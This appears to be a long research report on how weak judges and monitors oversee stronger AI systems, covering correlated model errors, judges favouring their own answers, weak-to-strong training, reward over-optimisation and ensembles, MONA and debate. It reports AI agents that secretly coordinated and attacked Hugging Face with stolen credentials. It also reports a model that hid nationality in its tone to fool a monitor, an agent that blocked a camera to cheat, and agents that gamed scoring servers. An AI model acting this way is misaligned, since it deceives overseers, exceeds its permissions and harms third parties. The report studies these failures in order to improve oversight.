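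Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory was within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. About 44% of the old-system readings should have been over the limit, so the auditors missed roughly 65% of these, assuming they rarely reported a clean factory as dirty. Under the new system, they missed about 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The difference between the systems therefore can't be due to better auditors. The experiment did not compare skilled auditors with unskilled ones, but it shows how much a stake in the result can offset an auditor's skill. An honest auditor with poor equipment who missed 40% of violations would have caught more than the qualified auditors did under the old system. Whether that auditor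 would have been better overall depends on how many false alarms they raised and how much harm those did, as with the two judges compared earlier.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories, although a few extreme readings among the other factories account for part of this difference. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. That fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

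The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, rechecks do little if factories can still choose their auditor, because auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Some false reporting continued even with all four changes in place. 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

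An overseer can have a stake even if it isn't paid. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR still depends on companies for access. It acknowledges that not wanting to discourage future invitations affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. In Gujarat, the researchers dealt with this kind of dependence by taking the choice of auditor away from the factory.

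### No blind spots in common

A judge with nothing to gain can still miss whatever the agent missed. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of bad actions. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of bad actions get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same cases, 20% get past, the same as with one reviewer. However, independent reviewers also block more good actions. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of good actions and any one of them can block an action, three independent reviewers will block about 14% of good actions, while three identical ones will block 5%.

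Real reviewers usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If two reviewers have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share of bad actions that both miss is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

A weaker judge can let fewer mistakes through than a skilled one if its misses are independent of the agent's. Suppose an agent checks its own work and overlooks 20% of its mistakes. Its developers can add a skilled judge that misses 15%, with a correlation of 0.6 between its misses and the agent's, or a weaker judge that misses 30% independently. With the skilled judge, 11.6% of the mistakes get past both checks, compared with 6% with the weaker judge.

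The skilled judge catches more mistakes in general, but the agent has already removed many of the ones this judge would catch. Of the mistakes that remain, the skilled judge misses 58% and the weaker one 30%. Even if the weaker judge missed half of them, it would still let fewer through. If the agent did not check its own work, the skilled judge would be the better choice.

### How similar are models' mistakes?

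Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. On questions with four options, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

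A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. If the two models above agreed on 91% of questions, they would score about 0.5. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to each option, not just its top choice.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the same trend using a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

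The same study estimates how this share depends on accuracy. On Helm, two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with about 58% when one is that far above average and the other is equally far below. So a weaker judge tends to share fewer of a strong agent's mistakes. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points to the share on Helm, but on a larger leaderboard of 349 models, sharing a company or a basic design mattered more than accuracy did.

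These results come from multiple-choice exams, and part of the trend might be an artefact of questions whose answer key is wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors, so two excellent models would seem to make the same mistake when both were right. A judge that makes different mistakes from the agent is also not necessarily useful. When a weak judge disagrees with a strong agent, the judge is often wrong, which produces false alarms.

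Still, a weak model may know things that a stronger one doesn't. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from small models that had already been trained on the task. The larger models improved more when their original mistakes were less like the small models' mistakes, even after accounting for differences in accuracy. The small model got some test cases right that the larger model got wrong even after training on the correct answers. Larger models trained on the small model's labels instead got 42% of these cases right.

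### Why adding judges helps so little

Developers often try to get around blind spots by taking a majority vote among several models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent judges they are worth is

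$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed. By the same formula, ten people chosen at random would be worth about 5.8 independent judges.

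The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Developers need correct answers to test the members against before they can identify the best one, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice for those who don't have them. But they should not treat a unanimous vote as nine separate opinions.

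Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and a panel of the best judge from each company was worth just 1.9 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason in writing before they answered also made their errors more alike. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges were worth about 3.5. The same arithmetic applies to panels of reward models.

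*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that when models from three companies made forecasts on 568 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome gives everyone a large error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. The range for people also comes from earlier research rather than from the same questions.

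### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge and an agent have the most in common when they are the same model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four companies answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer, so a model could not appear biased just because it wrote good answers.

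All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. They can't all have been right, because they gave their own answers an average place of about 3.4, and the places from 1 to 8 average 4.5. The study can't show which models were wrong because its review by doctors was unfinished.

| Judge | Average place of its answers, by all eight judges | Places by which it favoured its own answers |
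|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 |

The model with the lowest-ranked answers was the least biased, but among the other models, bias did not vary consistently with answer quality. Claude Opus 5 may be more biased than it appears in the table. The other judges already ranked its answers about second on average, so it could hardly have ranked them more than one place higher.

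Hiding the models' names made little difference. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. This suggests that the bias probably arises because a model writes the kind of answer it considers good and then judges by the same standard, not because it deliberately promotes itself. If so, self-preference comes mostly from missing the same flaws when writing and when judging, and telling a judge to be impartial would not remove it.

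Not every judge has this bias in every test. *UDA* (2025) compared the scores models gave their own answers with those from other judges. The differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models scored themselves lower than other judges did. Bias can also extend to related models. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own company's two models by 1.27 places, though this figure includes each judge's preference for its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found that those based on Qwen favoured a related model in nine of 12 pairings.

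Using a judge from another company removes the most obvious favouritism, but the judge may still prefer models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

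All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The correlation was 0.60 to 0.65 for the judges with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for those with 70 billion or more. A weak judge may share fewer mistakes with a strong agent, but the ones it does share seem to affect its verdict more. A developer who wants an independent judge therefore has to measure how similar its mistakes are to the agent's, rather than rely on its size or maker.

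### Resistance to being talked round

METR's investigation shows how an agent can influence a judge without addressing it. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) points out that some of the records ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Three researchers with six days on site could not read all that, so METR gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

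These analysis agents often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent's report did not make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, which METR had review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh because other agents on the message board had approved the attack. Those agents had no authority to approve an attack on another company.

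GPT-5.6 Sol also lacked independence in other ways. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and the rest ran on another OpenAI model. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own answers more than any other judge did. METR found no case of an analysis agent lying, but it could not rule out deception and was not confident that it would have noticed. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another from the same company, which they say is still an open question.

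The agents also made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Still, METR could not have done the investigation in the time it had without AI help, so *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) goes too far in treating the case as a failed test of the hope that people can use AI to counter dangerous AI. But the help left METR less sure of its account than it would have been after a simpler incident that people could examine themselves.

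A weaker model is easier to mislead, though some people argue that it makes a more trustworthy overseer because it is less able to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. If METR had used a much weaker model, it might have worried less about deliberate lies, but it would probably have had more errors to find. A weak judge may also be unable to recognise good work. In *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis*, Luthra, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested judges on security tasks such as spotting fraudulent email. Judges about as strong as the agent could not tell when its answers had become better than their own.

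Accuracy also does not guarantee resistance to influence. Of the two equally accurate decision models described earlier, only one was influenced by notes addressed to the evaluator. METR's analysis agents had received no such note, so a test of resistance should also include records in which the agent being judged explains its actions in a favourable light.

Withholding the agent's messages from the judge, as Anthropic does in Claude Code, can also help when the judge only has to decide whether a command is dangerous. METR could not do this because OpenAI had asked about the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Its analysis agents therefore had to examine the material most likely to persuade them.

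If the only judge that can handle the volume is skilled but of doubtful independence, an independent judge can recheck a random sample of its verdicts, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Rechecking is easy when anyone with the right instrument can measure the same chimney again. METR's researchers tried to spot-check their analysis agents but struggled, because short extracts from the records made little sense without a lot of context. Knowing that someone might check their work would make human auditors with income at risk more careful, but it may not have that effect on an AI judge. The rechecks could still be used to estimate how often the AI judge is wrong.

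## Does caution protect a weak judge whose verdicts train a stronger system?

When a judge's verdicts train the system it judges, the judge's mistakes can affect everything the system does afterwards. A strong system may still learn what the judge was trying to reward and become more accurate than the judge, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. Or it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

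### Students that outperform their teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the hopeful possibility at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

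$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the small teacher is right 60% of the time and its large student 70%. If the same large model reaches 80% when trained on correct labels instead, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

The large model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned much of what the task requires, so the labels mainly have to show it what its developers want. The teacher's mistakes are also hard to copy if they follow no simple pattern. Larger student models copied fewer of them than smaller ones did.

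The share of the gap that students recovered depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a teacher at the level of the much older GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer. Reward models do this task, so weak teachers were least useful for training judges.

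Burns and colleagues improved the language results by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method helps only if the student's answers can be trusted. If a strong model were confident about something its developers wanted to correct, the method could make the problem worse.

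Training for too long also did harm. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it learned to copy the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels. With only the weak labels, the gain would have been about 5 points. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical argument, and adds that the teacher must be well calibrated as well as accurate.

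People might be worse teachers than small models. Burns and colleagues point out that future systems will probably have learned a lot about how people behave, which could make human mistakes easier to copy.

### Better methods, found with the answers to hand

In 2026, AI agents found much better ways to train a stronger model with a weak teacher. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

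Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's own first guesses, which were much worse for code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance.

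The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct labels. A real weak overseer would lack this help, because nobody could build such a server for a task on which the system is better than every available judge. Some agents found shortcuts. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. The researchers disqualified such entries, which they could recognise because they understood the task.

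### Criticism instead of scores

A weak model may be more useful as a critic than as a judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic doesn't have to know the answer or find the exact mistake. A suggestion to check a special case may be enough.

In one test, a small Qwen model that solved 40% of competition mathematics problems commented on the work of a larger one that solved 72%. The larger model then solved 75%, or two more of the 60 problems. On an instruction-following test, comments from a small Phi model raised a larger one's score from 61.6% to 72.1%.

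Part of that gain probably came from the chance to revise, whatever the critic wrote. Jin and colleagues also gave the strong model critiques that had earlier led it to replace a right answer with a wrong one, where they could find any. Even with these, the strong model followed the instructions in at least one of 16 attempts on 88% of the tasks, compared with 78% when it got no critique and no revision. In the main comparison, the strong model never revises without a critique, so the comparison can't show how much the weak model contributed. On hard science questions, however, the bad critiques eliminated the gain, so the content of the critiques mattered there.

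The researchers then trained the strong model to give, without a critique, the answer it would have given with one. Its score for following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, and another model's score on science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7%. But they trained only on critiques that had led to a correct revised answer, so somebody had to know the correct answers. The science score also fluctuated during training and ended at 39.3%, and picking the best version also requires correct answers. Weak critics may therefore usefully supplement reliable labels, but this experiment doesn't show that they can replace those labels. Debate can also provide a training signal, but there the criticism comes from a rival as strong as the agent.

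### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Burns and colleagues trained their students on a fixed set of labels, but a chatbot in training usually keeps producing new answers for a reward model to score. This amounts to a search for the reward model's mistakes, even if nobody intends it.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the large model's choices between pairs of answers, and then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models. The smaller model's scores kept rising, while true quality, as measured by the large model, rose at first and then fell. This pattern is called over-optimisation.

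The simplest way to optimise is to generate many answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that true reward follows

$$R = d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The constant $\alpha$ is the rate at which true reward rises at the start, and $\beta$ determines how fast the judge's mistakes eat into the gain. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives:

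| Distance from original behaviour, $d$ | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, $R$ | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −2.4 |

With these illustrative constants, true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5. The gain is gone when $d$ reaches 10, and beyond that the model is worse than it was before optimisation. In the experiments, choosing the best of 60,000 answers took $d$ to about 3.2. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, increases $d$ much more. True reward under reinforcement learning follows $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, so it falls more gradually as $d$ grows.

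Random errors alone would not make true reward fall. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus random noise, and both vary equally. On average, half of a high score's lead over the mean is then luck, so the winning answer will be less good than its score suggests, but still better on average than an answer with a lower score. True reward falls only if something else happens, such as the search reaching unusual answers that the judge systematically overrates.

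Weaker judges were easier to exploit. True reward peaked higher when the reward model was larger or had more training data. Reward models of every size were little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the model being trained against the judge mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for both, and the small judge overrated both by about the same amount.

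That result is encouraging for weak overseers, but it comes from only two model sizes. The "true" judge was a GPT-3 model like the smaller ones, so any mistake it shared with them counted as good judgement. Real over-optimisation could therefore be worse than measured.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes small reward models and those trained on little data as especially open to reward hacking.

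### Weak judges that approve when in doubt

Training rewards every bad answer that the judge approves, so it is particularly important for a judge used in training to reject answers it is unsure about. Many weak judges approve them instead. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models mark short answers to trivia questions, with the correct answers provided. They describe each judge by the share of cases, $P_c$, in which it simply gives the right verdict, and by its leniency, $P_+$, the probability that it approves an answer in the remaining cases, whether or not the answer is correct. The judge therefore approves a wrong answer with probability $(1-P_c)P_+$ and rejects a right one with probability $(1-P_c)(1-P_+)$.

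| Judge | $P_c$ | Leniency, $P_+$ | Implied miss rate | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that small models are more inclined than large ones to approve when in doubt, but not all their figures fit this pattern. The two Llama 3.1 models are equally lenient, and the smaller one has more misses because it is in doubt about twice as often. The specialist judge JudgeLM is so strict that it has fewer misses than GPT-4 Turbo, but it would reject a quarter of all right answers. All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, developers can't assume that a less capable judge will compensate by being more cautious, so they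 have to build the caution in.

### Taking the lowest score

One way to do so is to train several reward models and give a high reward only when they all approve. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. They took the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R=\text{average}-\lambda\times\text{variance}$$

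The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement is penalised. Suppose five reward models all give the same answer a score of 2. Four of them give another answer 1, but the fifth gives it 9 because of some quirk.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Exploits one judge | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |

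Averaging rewards the answer that exploits the quirk, and both cautious rules reject it.

In the main experiments, reward models with 44 million parameters judged a language model with 1.4 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter judge measured true quality. The researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels because people often disagree about which answer is better. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules outperformed a single judge, by up to about 75%. Over-optimisation still occurred with averaging but not with the cautious rules.

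Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it with no noticeable loss of quality. With a single judge, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and quality fell. So a few cautious judges, each about a thirtieth of the agent's size, could safely train the agent for longer than a single judge could.

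The five reward models started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that panels work better when their members also differ in their pretraining. Even these panels did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some mistakes.

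### A mistake that every judge shares

A panel's scores cannot reveal an error that all its judges share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each judge's score is the true quality of the answer plus that judge's error. Suppose three judges score a confident-sounding answer at 6.8, 7.0 and 7.2. Its true quality might be 7, with small errors on either side, or it might be 4, with all three judges adding about 3 points for the confident tone. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases, so taking the lowest score gives 6.8 either way.

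Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a human label or a test of whether the answer works. That evidence must not contain the same mistake. A stronger AI judge may not be enough, since correlated errors are common even among models from different companies.

Afrin and Shihab also tested six ways of combining judges' scores. A small language model made 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems, and a panel of five judges chose one attempt per problem. At least one attempt was correct on 44 of the problems. Ranking attempts by their average score led to a correct choice on 12 problems, and ranking them by their lowest score from any judge led to 13. Using only the judge that had done best on separate problems led to 9. None of the rules was reliably better than the average.

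This need not contradict Coste and colleagues, who found that the cautious rules outperformed averaging in a search through thousands of answers, when many of the training labels were wrong. A search with only 32 attempts is less likely to find an answer that one judge greatly overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how much a chosen answer's score can be expected to overstate its quality, provided the judges' errors have no unusually long tails. This limit grows with the square root of $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of attempts, so going from 32 attempts to 1,024 raises it by about 41%.

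### Pessimism about the unfamiliar

Caution would protect against shared mistakes if the panel contained every plausible view of what is good. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an ideal agent. In rough terms, the agent keeps a long list of possible explanations of how the world works and what earns reward, each with a probability. It selects the most probable explanations until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%. It then judges each plan by the worst result that any of the selected explanations predicts, and picks the plan whose worst result is best.

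For example, an agent might assign probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% to four explanations. At the 95% setting it considers the top three. All three predict that a familiar plan will earn 0.5. For a new plan, the top two predict 0.9 and the third predicts 0.1, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. At an 85% setting it would consider only the top two and choose the new plan.

A pessimistic agent would never learn much alone, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person. It does this when the mentor seems likely to do considerably better than the agent's pessimistic estimate of how it would do itself. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove that, for any event simple enough to fall within a chosen class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause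 it. This holds even if nobody has thought of the event or could describe it.

The mentor here needs much less ability than a judge would. A person may not recognise that a clever plan would end in disaster, but can still be trusted not to carry out such a plan, because they would never think of it. The agent learns from what the mentor does, so nobody has to evaluate plans too complicated for them.

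No one can build this agent as described, because it would take an impossible amount of computation. The proofs also assume that the true explanation is on the agent's list. Taking the lowest of five reward models' scores is a crude approximation of the agent. It fails when all five models have learned the same mistake, because the truth is then missing from the list.

### Approving steps in advance

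A developer can also limit what training rewards, so that the judge has fewer tricks to detect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this by changing when the judge gives its verdict. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for everything that follows from it:

$$\text{reward now}+\text{expected future rewards}$$

An agent can therefore learn to use an early step to set up a trick that pays off later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the future rewards with an overseer's opinion:

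$$\text{reward now}+\text{overseer's approval of the step}$$

The overseer judges how useful the step seems likely to be, without seeing how it turns out. If a step succeeds only through a trick that the overseer doesn't foresee, it gets no extra reward, so training gives the agent no reason to learn it, and the overseer doesn't need to detect the trick.

In one test, a Gemini model had to decide on made-up loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, then decided using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time, so the model could make more correct decisions by cheating.

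With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh and as a cause for concern when the applicant was English, and the monitor hardly ever objected. With MONA, the monitor was just as easy to fool, but the model reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

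In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. MONA led to lower measured scores, but separate tests showed that its programs were better. The third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes.

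The approval did not have to be accurate. Adding random noise to it in the grid world made the agent worse at its task, but letting the agent plan a few steps ahead restored good performance. Even with a lot of noise, there was a planning range that did not lead to cheating. Random mistakes by a weak overseer may therefore make the agent less useful rather than less safe.

MONA has two important weaknesses. First, hacking returns if approval depends on the outcomes of the agent's actions. When the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and based approval on the result, the agent learned to pass nationality to that copy through its tone. Second, MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattering the overseer or writing a program that merely recites the expected test results, because the agent still has reason to make a bad step look good. A weak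 judge therefore needs steps small enough for it to evaluate, but some harmful actions can't be divided into smaller steps.

### What caution costs

A cautious judge gives no reward for good work that is too unfamiliar for it to recognise. In AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol, top players thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a blunder, and only later saw it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm.

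Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the box-pushing task. In the original runs with a neural network, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples, the agent still never cheated, but in the best run it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's agent had 1,536 training steps and the original had about a million, so the drop is not a reliable estimate of how much caution reduces performance. An agent with so little training also might not have learned to cheat under any overseer.

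Whether caution is worth the benefits it gives up depends on the stakes. By the earlier rule for weighing misses against false alarms, refusing an unfamiliar strategy with a 1% chance of being harmful makes sense only if the harm would be at least about a hundred times the benefit. But a judge can easily underestimate that chance. Even if only 1% of all unfamiliar strategies are harmful, the share may be much greater among those that training finds, because training also favours strategies that the judge scores highly by mistake.

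Caution can also work against weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns and colleagues got their best language results by encouraging the strong model to disagree with its weak teacher's labels, whereas a cautious judge rewards the model for staying within what the judge understands. Developers don't have to choose between caution and generalisation when they can reliably test the final result. AlphaGo could safely learn moves that no expert understood because the rules of Go determine who has won.

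## Can debate between strong systems make up for a weak judge?

Debate is meant for work that people can't check for themselves. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) gives the example of an AI system that writes a long report on public policy. People who don't understand the science behind the report can't tell whether it is any good, so they can't reward the system for good work.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to make up for a weak judge in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They conjectured that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, and they worked out how much a weak judge could learn from two perfect debaters.

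### A trillion steps and one check

A judge working alone can settle problems in P, which a computer can solve quickly. With one adviser, the judge can also confirm yes answers to problems in NP. For example, if a workable exam timetable exists, the adviser can produce it. But the adviser may have no short way to show that none exists. Two rival advisers can settle that question easily, because if one falsely claims that no timetable works, the other can produce one that does.

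Debate can settle much harder problems too. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters.

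To see why, take a program that runs for about a trillion steps and uses little memory. Alice says that it ends with the answer "yes", and Bob says that it doesn't. The judge can check one step but not a trillion, so the debate goes like this:

1. Alice writes down what the memory contains halfway through the run.
2. Bob says which half contains a mistake.
3. Alice writes down the contents halfway through that half, and Bob picks again.
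4. After about 40 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

If Alice is lying, the run she describes starts correctly and ends wrongly, so at least one half contains an error. Bob can work out what the memory should contain, so he always knows which half to pick. After 40 rounds, the error is in a single step, where the judge can see it. If Alice is telling the truth, every step Bob could pick is correct, and she wins. A program with $T$ steps takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds, so doubling its length adds one round.

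This kind of debate can't settle anything beyond PSPACE, because a computer could work out who should win by trying every possible move in turn, which takes a very long time but little memory.

The result depends on the judge getting the last step right, both debaters playing perfectly, and the question splitting into exact steps. A claim that a new drug is safe doesn't come with a list of memory contents, and the last step in debating it might be to judge whether one study supports one sentence.

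### Flaws that neither side can find

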